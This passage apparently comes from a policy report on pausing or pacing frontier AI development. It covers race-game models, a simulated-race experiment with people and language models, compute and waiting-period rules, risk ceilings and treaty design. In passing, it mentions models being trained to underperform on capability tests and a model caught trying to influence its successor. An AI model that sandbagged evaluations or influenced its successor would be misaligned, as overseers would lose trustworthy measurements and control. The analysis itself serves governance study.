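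Which pattern is stable depends on how a firm's profit responds to progress. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own development at full speed raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's development lowers it. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the safety threshold. If that risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both patterns are stable. Above (1 − g)α, racing no longer is. (When the risk rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant risk that would make racing equally profitable.)

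If α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, which are again invented values, a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 35% and cuts its rival's by 18%.

| Progress of safety research, g | Only racing is stable | Both patterns are stable | Racing is no longer stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of full development speed | Annual risk rate below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Above 0.15 |
| 80% of full development speed | Below 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.06 | Above 0.06 |

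A rate of 0.05 means roughly a 5% chance of disaster within a year. So if safety research runs at half speed, two such firms would keep racing at a 4% annual risk of losing everything. The lower limit is the extra growth the two firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the danger is smaller than that, neither firm has a commercial reason to slow down, so a slowdown has to come from law or conscience.

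In the middle range both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This is 1.5% less, so a small reward could be enough to get a leader in that position to slow down.

Faster safety research lowers both limits, as the table shows, so a designer has a reason to fund it even before a pause starts. Under pacing, the leader waits while the follower has no limit until it catches up. This adds no risk here because only the strongest model is dangerous. It would add risk if the follower were careless, or if a weaker model could also cause a disaster.

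Fudenberg and Koh then assume that firms can hide their internal models for a fixed time before release. A firm that cheats builds up a lead before its rival notices. With g at one half and a delay of six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. In part of the range where pacing would otherwise be stable, it lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the delay.

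### When a stop is final

A firm in this model can restart development after pausing, and the threat to do so helps deter its rival from breaking the pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers a case closer to a permanent ban, where a firm that stops can never restart. Only development is dangerous in that model, so the risk ends when both firms stop, and they keep their profits from then on.

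If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends within known bounds. The firms take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point at which a firm would stop if it always believed its rival was about to stop. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will notice and will have no reason to continue alone.

The gap between those bounds shows how much competition can delay stopping. In an example where firms use the technology to cut their production costs, a monopolist stops after 0.51 units of time and competitors after at most 0.59, a delay of at most 15%. In another, where a technical lead wins customers from the rival, a monopolist stops after about 1.9 units and competitors after at most about 3.5, a delay of up to about 80%.

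Delay and distrust make a pause harder to achieve. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. In one of the paper's examples, development carries a very high risk rate of 1 per unit of time. If the unit is a year and it takes two years on average to notice a stop, both firms race to disaster whenever each puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Above about 17%, two rational firms become less likely to race endlessly as that chance rises.

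Faster detection can even prevent a pause. If each firm thinks its rival has an 8% chance of being rational, rational firms can agree to stop on a fixed date when detection takes longer than about 2.3 years, because waiting to see whether the rival has stopped would take too long. If detection is faster than that, each firm prefers to wait and check, and nobody stops. Cooperation returns only when detection takes less than about seven months. This odd result comes from a model with an extreme level of danger, and I wouldn't cite it against inspections. It does suggest that inspectors should be in place on the day a pause starts, so that neither firm gains by waiting.

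Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after everyone has stopped. Firms that already face a high risk of disaster have less future profit to protect, so a uniformly higher risk makes them race for longer. Securing existing models would therefore make stopping safer and more attractive.

### What people and language models did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people respond to danger as rational firms do in a model. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to run a company in a technology race. The analysis covers 338 people.

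In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and always paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

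From the second round on, people chose Safe 36% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 44% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no difference. They added the 10% group later.

The prize helps to explain why so many people took the risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each. If one chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and expects about 99 points. Two players who always choose Unsafe expect about 7 points each. When a tiny lead takes the whole prize, a small breach is very tempting, and a penalty proportional to the breach does little to deter it.

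People mostly reacted to each other. In the simpler version of the analysis, the odds that someone would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker, because people who were behind chose Unsafe more often only in some versions of the analysis and after some kinds of previous round, and the researchers had not planned these tests in advance.

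Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game at the same three risk levels. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Safe 44% of the time. The rate was 83% for GPT-5-nano, 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, 67% for Claude Opus 5, 46% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 17% and 27% for the three Gemini models.

These rates may not mean much. When tested, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the game's rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Telling models to be more or less willing to take risks changed their rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, so a designer who used language models to simulate a pause could get almost any result by changing the prompt.

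The human experiment is better evidence, though players had only a few pounds at stake and no board, regulator or customers. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, and players could not sign an agreement. We can't use the experiment to estimate how often Anthropic or Meta would cheat. But it gives some support to the idea that visible restraint by one side encourages restraint by the other, and it gives us reason not to assume that a bigger danger automatically produces more caution.

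### Where the assumptions fail

The thresholds apply when both actors agree on how dangerous racing is. Suppose the follower in the first example thinks racing carries a 1% chance of disaster instead of 10%, with the same gain in speed. Its threshold rises from 2.8 to about 37. With C at 2.8, it would need a payment worth 22% of the value of winning, instead of almost nothing. Test results that convince a skeptical follower of the danger could therefore do more to make a pause acceptable than any realistic payment.

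Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perceived cost of disaster is rising, and point to open letters, polls and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. These show concern, but nobody can derive a value of C from them. A government is also not a single actor. The researchers note that a US president faces an election every four years, and may care more about having a lead before the vote than about safety afterwards.

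Most of these models have only two players, but at least five American companies matter, and so does China. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a pause harder to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin*, the upper bound on the race still holds with more than two firms, but only if all of them see every stop immediately. A designer can calculate each follower's threshold separately. If the pause needs all of them, whether it lasts depends on the follower with the largest gap between its threshold and its own estimate of C.

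Researchers also disagree about whether actors should know each other's capabilities. Roussel and colleagues, following Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead makes a pause easier. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden internal models make pacing harder. Both can be right, because a company can be unsure of a rival's exact position and still know whether it is cheating. Inspectors could confirm that a company has kept to its limit without telling its rivals how good its models are.

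Finally, a company does not bear most of the harm a disaster would do to others, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. In the first model, a company that is wiped out gets zero, the same as one that loses a winner-takes-all race, so a purely commercial firm has a C of zero. That is below both thresholds in the example, so to pause alongside a paused rival, the leader would need an inducement worth 12% of the value of winning, and the follower 18%. If winning were worth $1 trillion, that would be about $120 billion and $180 billion.

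Those sums depend heavily on how much the winner takes. If W falls from 1 to 0.5, so that the second-place company still has a business worth half the winner's, the leader needs only about $21 billion and the follower about $58 billion.

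## Choosing what to limit and how tightly

The compensation a company wants for joining a pause depends on what it has to give up. For example, a rule that leaves its research chips idle costs it more than one that lets it use them to serve customers. So the designer has to choose what to limit before working out any payment.

Leicht sorts the choices into limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and limits on speed itself. In *How to pace the US frontier*, which it drafted in about a week in the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four rules that the US government could impose on frontier companies:

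- Use all compute to serve outside customers.
- Use at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research.
- Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago.
- Keep the assessed risk of catastrophe below a ceiling.

The project would start with the customers-only rule, which needs almost no preparation. It would then switch to either the minimum shares or the age limit, and bring in the risk ceiling once competent assessors exist.

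### Capping the size of training runs

Before these proposals, regulators in the US and the EU were using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models needed oversight. Heim and Koessler (2024) defended this choice in *Training Compute Thresholds*, arguing that training compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities, that companies can measure it early and that outsiders can verify it. A pause could turn such a threshold into a cap by forbidding training runs above it.

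An inspector can check a cap on training compute by estimating a company's largest possible run, which takes little more than multiplying the number of chips it has by their speed and how long they ran. For example, a hundred thousand H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

But companies can argue over what belongs in the total, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that unclear accounting creates loopholes. For example, a company could have one large model write the training data for another and leave that work out of the total. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* also points out that a model trained below the cap could still become more capable, because developers now get better results by giving a model more compute while it runs.

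A training cap lets companies keep earning money from existing models. It restricts the leader most, because followers can keep scaling up until they reach the cap. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, capabilities will jump after a cap only if the cap ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been without it, so raising the cap in steps would be safer.

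### Using all compute to serve customers

A customers-only rule stops experiments as well as training runs, so it closes most of the gaps in a training cap. Companies would have to idle any chips they couldn't use for customers. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose this rule today. Embedded evaluators would check that work logged as customer service really was. The project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient if penalties were harsh enough.

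A company that knew the rule was coming could generate training data in advance. It could also keep making existing models cheaper to run. During the pause, it could sell a partner access to its models, and the partner could use them to produce training data and send it back. To prevent this, the project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on anything customers write or receive.

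The rule would most hurt developers with few customers. OpenAI could probably fill many of its research chips with paying users, while a company without a product would have to leave its chips idle or rent them out. The rule also leaves no compute for safety research, even though the pause is meant to buy time for safety. The project would like to reserve a minimum amount of compute for safety research but thinks it would be hard to stop companies from using that compute for capability research. It treats the rule as a stopgap.

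### Reserving shares for customers and safety research

Minimum shares are looser. The project assumes that a company meeting the 70% and 25% minimums would spend the remaining 5% on capability research. Take a company that divides its compute roughly as OpenAI did in 2025:

| Use of compute | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 5% | Falls tenfold |
| Safety research | 5% | 25% | Rises fivefold |
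| Serving customers | 45% | 70% | Rises by 56% |

Nobody knows exactly how much a tenfold cut in research compute would slow progress. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute (an exponent of 0.5), it falls by a factor of about 3.2, and a year's progress takes a little over three years. The pace only halves if the exponent is 0.3, and falls to a fifth if it is 0.7.

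Safety research can also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes these gains would equal those from spending another 5% of compute on capability research. The effective cut is then fivefold, and under the square-root rule the pace falls by a factor of about 2.2.

The company can now serve 56% more customers with the same chips. It earns more only if customers want the extra capacity, and prices might fall if every company expanded at once. Even so, it is much easier to persuade a board to accept this rule than a rule that leaves chips idle.

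The same minimums would affect companies differently. Suppose a company behind the leader already spends 70% of its compute on customers, 25% on capability research and 5% on safety. Its research compute would fall fivefold and its pace would fall by a factor of about 2.2, so it would slow less than the leader. It may therefore like the rule, although it would gain no capacity to serve customers. Meta, which says it commits a significant majority of its compute to serving people, might be in this position.

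A limit set as a share of compute also weakens as the total grows. If the company in the table tripled its chips every year, 5% of its total would equal its old research compute after about two years. A fixed limit avoids this. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests limiting research compute to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero.

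### How auditors would check the shares

Larsen and Dean describe how a company could account for its compute. It would log the user, chip type and hours for every job, then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Customer service counts too if the company later trains on the results. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

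They admit there are many edge cases. Leicht thinks limits on inputs are easy to measure and agree to but also fairly easy to game. A coding assistant that a company's engineers use all day could be helping with billing software or with the next model, and you couldn't tell which from a log of chip hours.

The AI Futures Project cleverly avoids part of this problem by having auditors check whether the company has published its safety research, instead of judging whether each project was really about safety. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay the full cost and have to give the results to its rivals.

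However, a company that must publish its code may refuse to run safety experiments on its best models, which would make the research less useful. The project would therefore let auditors exempt some code, such as code that reveals a model's design. It would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the arrangement worked.

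A 25% minimum would require Anthropic to use roughly six times as much compute for safety as it does now. Its safety work uses about 6% of its research compute, which is about 4% of its total compute if research takes two-thirds of the total. It is unclear whether any company has enough good safety projects to use a quarter of its compute.

### Making new models wait before they help with research

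As AI systems do more of the research, the designer of a pause can limit which systems a company may use for that work. Under the nine-month rule, a company could train a new model and sell it immediately, but its researchers would have to keep using older ones.

Amodei proposes a milder version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The waiting period is one of five principles he wants in law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

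Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to Parekh, its staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between 14 days and 60 days to investor pressure to keep up in the race.

Anthropic's test of how well its models speed up training code gives a feel for these waits. If the average speedup grew at a constant rate from May 2025, these are the speedups that researchers could have gotten in April 2026 under each rule:

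| Waiting period | Speedup from the newest permitted model |
|---|---|
| None | 52x |
| 14 days | 46x |
| 60 days | 31x |
| 90 days | 24x |
| Nine months | 5x |

This is one narrow test, and faster training code does not speed up all AI research by the same factor. But the test shows why the length of the wait matters.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

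Gould and Bostock (2026) got a similar result for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimating that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are small because research continues with the best permitted model, which is only slightly behind. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they are not independent. By comparison, Larsen and Dean expect their 15% cap to gain about a year.

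Advocates of a full halt find the offer absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away, in which case the 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks even if each one delayed progress by its full length. He compares the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the driver ought to stop.

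Anthropic is also postponing the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Although this is longer than a 14-day wait, in Lifland's model it delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer.

Waiting periods are harder to check than compute shares. Auditors would have to look at what a model did and decide whether it was AI research. Exemptions for safety research make this harder, and the AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. A company could also release many small upgrades and argue that none of them was significantly more capable. Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

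If the rule binds only frontier companies, it leaves another gap. A small developer could buy access to the new model on the day of its release and use it for its own AI research, while the company that built it had to wait.

The rule would mainly burden companies that rely heavily on their own models for research, as Anthropic does. They would keep their revenue, since customers could use new models immediately. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development can accept the rule without giving up much, because in their view older models are nearly as useful for research.

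### Limiting releases or capabilities

Release dates are the easiest thing to check because they are public. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, an online essay, proposes a minimum interval between a company's frontier releases. Companies would first delay their next release by two weeks. The interval would then grow by about two weeks with each release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. The essay puts the current gap at four to six weeks, so a 12-week interval would mean a third to a half as many releases.

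Followers might accept this readily, since a few weeks is short compared with the months they are behind. If a rival broke the deal, everyone could shorten the intervals again. The main cost is lost revenue from new models, and the company with the next big release ready would lose the most.

But releases are the wrong thing to limit, because a company could keep its strongest model internal and use it to build the next one, while the public and most officials saw only older models. It could also avoid the limit by calling a major release a minor update, since the essay exempts minor updates. The nine-month rule would reduce this secrecy, because customers could use a new model well before the company's own researchers did.

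Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. That may prevent harm, but it should not count as a pause in development.

A more direct approach is to limit capability itself. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become. A regulator could use a combined score from many tests to limit how capable models may become or how fast their capability may grow. Companies might then train their models to do badly on those tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and searching the company's research records for signs of cheating.

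According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would let a federal agency require companies to set and follow limits on either the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development.

### Putting a ceiling on risk

These limits are all proxies for danger. A careful company faces the same compute limit as a reckless one, so it gains nothing from its care. In August, the AI Futures Project therefore considered a ceiling on risk to be the best rule in principle. Under this rule, several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations would cause a catastrophe over a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company, would have to stay below the ceiling.

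Such a ceiling would reward safety work directly. Companies could agree to switch to AI designs that were safer but a tenth as efficient, because doing so would lower all their scores. If a company caught a model trying to influence its successor, it could withdraw that model and continue its other work. The companies with the weakest safeguards would bear most of the burden.

The project illustrates the rule with a ceiling of roughly 1% a month. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 17 months is

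1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40.

So a seemingly strict ceiling of 1% a month allows a 40% chance of disaster. The project calls this level of risk enormously high. It cites an aviation rule that allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour. In defense of the ceiling, the project argues that racing at full speed might carry a 75% risk, and that 40% might be the lowest risk the United States could achieve alone without losing its lead over China.

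A monthly ceiling can also increase the total risk by prolonging the dangerous period. If the rule slows development so much that this period lasts 36 months instead of 18, and each company stays at its limit, the total risk rises from about 42% to 66%. Keeping it near 40% would require lowering the ceiling to about 0.47% a month. Adding companies also raises the total, and five would reach 57% in 17 months. It would be better to set a limit on total risk for the whole period and divide it among the companies.

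Westover's main objection is that nobody knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Under heavy pressure to continue, assessors would probably approve dangerous work, which would give the company official backing for it. Lifland agrees that the science is poor and that disputed judgments are probably unavoidable. He still wants the government to have the power to block a model, because he thinks that is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

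Westover also thinks that stopping only when a model looks dangerous is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. The project's August proposal partly addresses this by having assessors look ahead and judge the whole company, including what it would do if a training run produced a stronger model than expected. But someone could still steal a company's methods and use them carelessly, and the project concedes that this danger is hard to include in a short-term estimate for one company.

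If risk scores depend on judgment, an official could also use them to punish a disliked company or help a favored one, and nobody could prove it. Using several assessors with fixed weights makes this harder, but a government could still choose friendly assessors. The project accepts that compute limits are safer in this respect, since a false compute record is easier to expose than a biased opinion.

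Westover also worries that a risk rule could stop development for too long and let an adversary pull ahead. The August proposal would relax the ceiling if China sped up, which answers the objection but means the limit would no longer depend only on how dangerous the work is.

The AI Futures Project published Westover's criticism on its site three months after calling the risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal rule. For now, Westover prefers a six-month waiting period or a cap on research compute, and would use risk assessments to help decide how fast AI should progress overall. That seems the right use for them at present, because an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten can still help a government decide whether to tighten a compute limit. It is a weak basis for telling one company to stop and another to continue.

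### How the limits compare

The entries below are judgments, and a badly written rule could do worse on any of them.

| Limit | Strictness | Revenue preserved | Ease of checking | Room for favoritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute to customers | Very high | High at first | Fairly easy | Low |
| 70% customers, 25% safety | High | High, and may grow | Moderate | Low |
| Nine-month-old models for research | Rises as AI does more of the research | Nearly all | Hard | Moderate |
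| 60-to-90-day wait | Low | Nearly all | Hard | Moderate |
| Training-compute cap | Moderate, falling as methods improve | High at first | Easy for large runs | Low |
| Minimum time between releases | Low | Moderate | Very easy | Low |
| Risk ceiling | Depends on the level | Uncertain | Very hard | High |

"Low" room for favoritism refers to how officials apply a rule once its numbers are fixed. They could still favor a company when they choose the numbers. A government that wanted to hurt Anthropic could set a high minimum share of compute that companies must spend on customers, since Anthropic spends less than a third of its compute on them. After its dispute with the White House in February, Anthropic has reason to want that minimum settled before it agrees to anything.

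### Why the most acceptable limits may slow the wrong stage

Minimum compute shares would probably be among the easiest strict limits for companies to accept, because companies would keep their customers and could check that their rivals must meet the same minimums. But the AI Futures Project found that most of the delay from a constant share comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer more of the delay to come later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and stronger AI systems can help with safety research.

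Suppose that at full speed AI would need 12 months to reach the point where it does most AI research, and four more to become superintelligent. If a compute limit made both stages take 3.2 times as long, they would last about 38 and 13 months. The limit would add about 35 months, but 26 of them would come before the second and most dangerous stage begins.

A waiting period, by contrast, becomes stricter as AI research speeds up. When each generation of models takes a year to build, a nine-month wait means that researchers can use the previous model for only the last three months of that year. When a generation takes one month, they have to use a model that is nine generations old. The 60-day version has the same advantage but is too short to gain much time.

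Slowing early is still useful because it lets companies and auditors practice and leaves thieves less to steal while security is poor. Westover adds that a company that gives something up now is more credible than one that promises to stop later. The argument for waiting depends on governments recognizing the dangerous stage and acting within weeks, and their record so far gives little reason to expect that.

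*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that an early pause can waste time, because safety work achieves less early on and nobody learns how close the dangerous period is. It recommends limits that regulators can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes shifting resources away from risky automated research only after a threshold is crossed. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* expresses more doubt that pacing is worth its downsides, and recommends only measures that would do little harm if the feared risks never appeared.

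An agreement could combine these views by starting with a mild limit that tightens automatically. For example, capability research might get up to 25% of compute now, 15% once AI had doubled the pace of research, and 5% once AI had tripled it. Embedded evaluators would have to measure the pace, since a company could otherwise avoid a tighter limit by hiding its progress.

The first trigger might be close. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note that Forethought calls rough, treats a doubling of software progress as a warning sign. It recommends that a company that sees this sign pause unless it already has strong protections, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing its models. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according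 to The Straits Times. The two measures may not match exactly, but a designer shouldn't assume there is plenty of time before the later stage. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

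## Deciding how much strictness to give up for wider participation

After choosing what to limit, the designer of a pause has to decide how strict the limit should be. An 80% cut in research compute slows a company far more than a 30% cut, but fewer companies would accept it. Researchers who study treaties on trade, arms and pollution describe this as a tradeoff between breadth (how many parties join) and depth (how much the members have to change). Their results apply only partly to AI, because a single developer might cause a disaster by itself, which a single polluter can rarely do.

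### High compliance can hide a weak rule

States keep most of the treaties they sign and seldom punish each other for breaches, so some political scientists concluded that punishment hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, responded with a story about school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes than others, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments can choose treaties they will find easy to keep.

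Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. The first SALT agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. States' compliance with such limits is weak evidence that they would comply with stricter ones.

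A designer should judge a pause by the same baseline, which is what companies would have done without it. If a company would have doubled its research compute next year, a freeze at today's level removes half of what it would have used. A company that already planned to use only 30% of its compute for research gives up nothing under a 30% cap, so even its full compliance doesn't slow development.

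Deeper agreements also need heavier penalties. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two states start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a while. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the agreement. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent one cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

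A large enough penalty can get companies to follow an expensive rule, as it did with oil tankers. Until 1978, tankers discharged several times as much oil as the rules allowed. A new treaty then required expensive separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain ships that lacked the necessary certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and almost every owner complied.

The START treaty, which cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40% without enforcement provisions, looks like a counterexample. Downs and colleagues doubt that the treaty was as deep as it seems, because the Soviet system that built the arsenal no longer existed.

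### Why voluntary agreements stay small or shallow

Barrett (1999), in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without an outside enforcer. He assumed that each country follows its own interest and that the group will not carry out a threat that would hurt all its members. The limit depends on the problem and ranges from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

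An example with invented numbers shows why the group can be so small. Ten identical countries each gain 1 for every unit of pollution that any of them removes. Removing *a* units costs a country *a*²/2. A country acting alone removes 1 unit. A coalition of *m* countries counts the benefit to all its members, so each member removes *m* units. If a member leaves, the others continue as a smaller coalition with lower targets.

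| Members | Each member removes | A member gets by staying | A member gets by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

No coalition larger than three lasts, so the countries together remove only 16 of the 100 units they could have removed. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) reports the same limit of two or three members for this kind of problem, however many countries there are.

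If all ten countries instead removed just 2 units each, the total would be 20 and each country would get 18, more than any country gets with a coalition of three. Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* (2002) explains when such a "broad but shallow" treaty is better than a "narrow but deep" one. Barrett requires every country to take part and somewhat weakens the usual assumption about rationality.

The example suggests why he has to weaken it. A country that left the shallow treaty would get 18.5 if the other nine carried on, so those nine have to threaten to stop too. But stopping would cut their own payoff from 17 to 9.5, so the country might not believe the threat.

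A pause that takes effect only when every necessary party has signed depends on a similar threat, that the others won't pause if one refuses. The threat is more believable when AI developers make it, because a company that paused while a rival kept developing frontier AI could lose its lead.

### How much participation a penalty can buy

Nordhaus models a club of countries that promise a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from nonmembers. His model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins if doing so makes it better off.

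At a carbon price of $25 a ton, with all the other rich countries already in the club, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out if there is no tariff. A 4% tariff makes it $44.1 billion a year better off joining.

Nordhaus tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%. No region joined at any price without a tariff.

| Carbon price per ton | Participation |
|---|---|
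| $12.50 | All or most regions join even at very low tariffs |
| $25 | Six regions stay out at a 1% tariff; all join at slightly higher tariffs |
| $50 | About three regions join at 2%; all but two join at 6% |
| $100 | About four regions join at 9%; some stay out even at 10% |

At medium tariffs, the $100 club achieves a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 club, because so many regions would rather pay the tariff than join. In the model, quadrupling the carbon price quadruples the cut in emissions and raises the cost roughly sixteenfold, but it does not increase the tariff's harm to an outsider.

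The designer of a pause should therefore estimate the largest penalty that outsiders would believe, then choose the level of strictness that penalty can support. A stricter pause could lose members and slow AI development less overall.

Nordhaus's penalties are unusually easy for members to impose, because members profit from the tariffs and he assumes that nobody retaliates. Countries would have to change trade law to make that assumption realistic. Penalties for staying out of a pause may cost the parties that impose them much more than these tariffs would.

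### Giving members different limits

The usual argument for keeping reluctant states out of a treaty assumes that all members must have the same limit. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates this argument with eleven states voting on one pollution level, where the median state's preference wins. If all eleven join, they adopt the level preferred by the sixth-greenest state. If only the five greenest join, they adopt the stricter level preferred by the third-greenest.

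In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member. If any invited state rejects it, bargaining moves to another round. The proposer offers each state just enough to make it sign and comply. Without a treaty, four states in his example would each choose a pollution level of 1, and a more reluctant state would choose 2.

| Pollution by | No treaty | Treaty without the reluctant state | Treaty with all five |
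|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three willing states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| All five | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

The reluctant state cuts its pollution by only a third, but the three willing states then accept much tighter limits because they gain from its cut. Including the reluctant state therefore makes the treaty stricter overall.

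The result depends heavily on the rule that every state must accept the treaty for it to take effect. The reluctant state would be better off outside a treaty among the other four, and it signs only because its refusal would block that treaty. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties seldom need every relevant state to join. His tradeoff also reappears when members have to share a single policy, as countries with a common currency do.

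A full pause leaves the designer few choices, because every member's limit on capability research is zero. The designer can still vary the length of the pause or what each company gets in return. With pacing, the designer can also vary the limits themselves.

### Three offers compared

Suppose a leader has 60 units of research compute, a follower has 30, and a group of small developers has 10 between them. The designer considers three offers:

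- An 80% cut for everyone, which only the leader accepts. It removes 48 units.
- A 30% cut for everyone, which all accept. It removes 30 units.
- Cuts of 80% for the leader, 50% for the follower and 10% for the small developers, which all accept. They remove 48 + 15 + 1 = 64 units.

The graded offer removes a third more compute than the strict one and more than twice as much as the mild one. But these results depend on assumptions about which parties would accept each offer. To replace those assumptions with estimates, the designer would need to work out each party's acceptance threshold, as in the earlier race models.

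It is especially doubtful that the leader would accept, because it would go from having twice the follower's research compute to having less, at 12 units against 15. Reducing the leader's cut to 70% would leave it with 18 units and keep it ahead. The total removed would then be 58 units, still well above the 48 removed under the strict offer.

The small developers contribute only 1 of the 64 units, so the designer could exempt them entirely and lose almost nothing at first. The follower contributes 15, which is nearly all of the graded offer's advantage over the strict one.

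### When one refusal undoes the total

The designer has to look at the largest research effort left outside the rules as well as the total compute, because the first developer to build an uncontrollable AI system could cause a disaster however little its rivals were doing. Looking only at the total would make sense if every unit of compute were about equally dangerous, just as it hardly matters in the climate models who emits a ton of carbon.

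| Offer | Units removed | Leader, follower and small developers keep | Largest effort outside the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, only the leader accepts | 48 | 12, 30, 10 | 30 |
| Mild, all accept | 30 | 42, 21, 7 | None |
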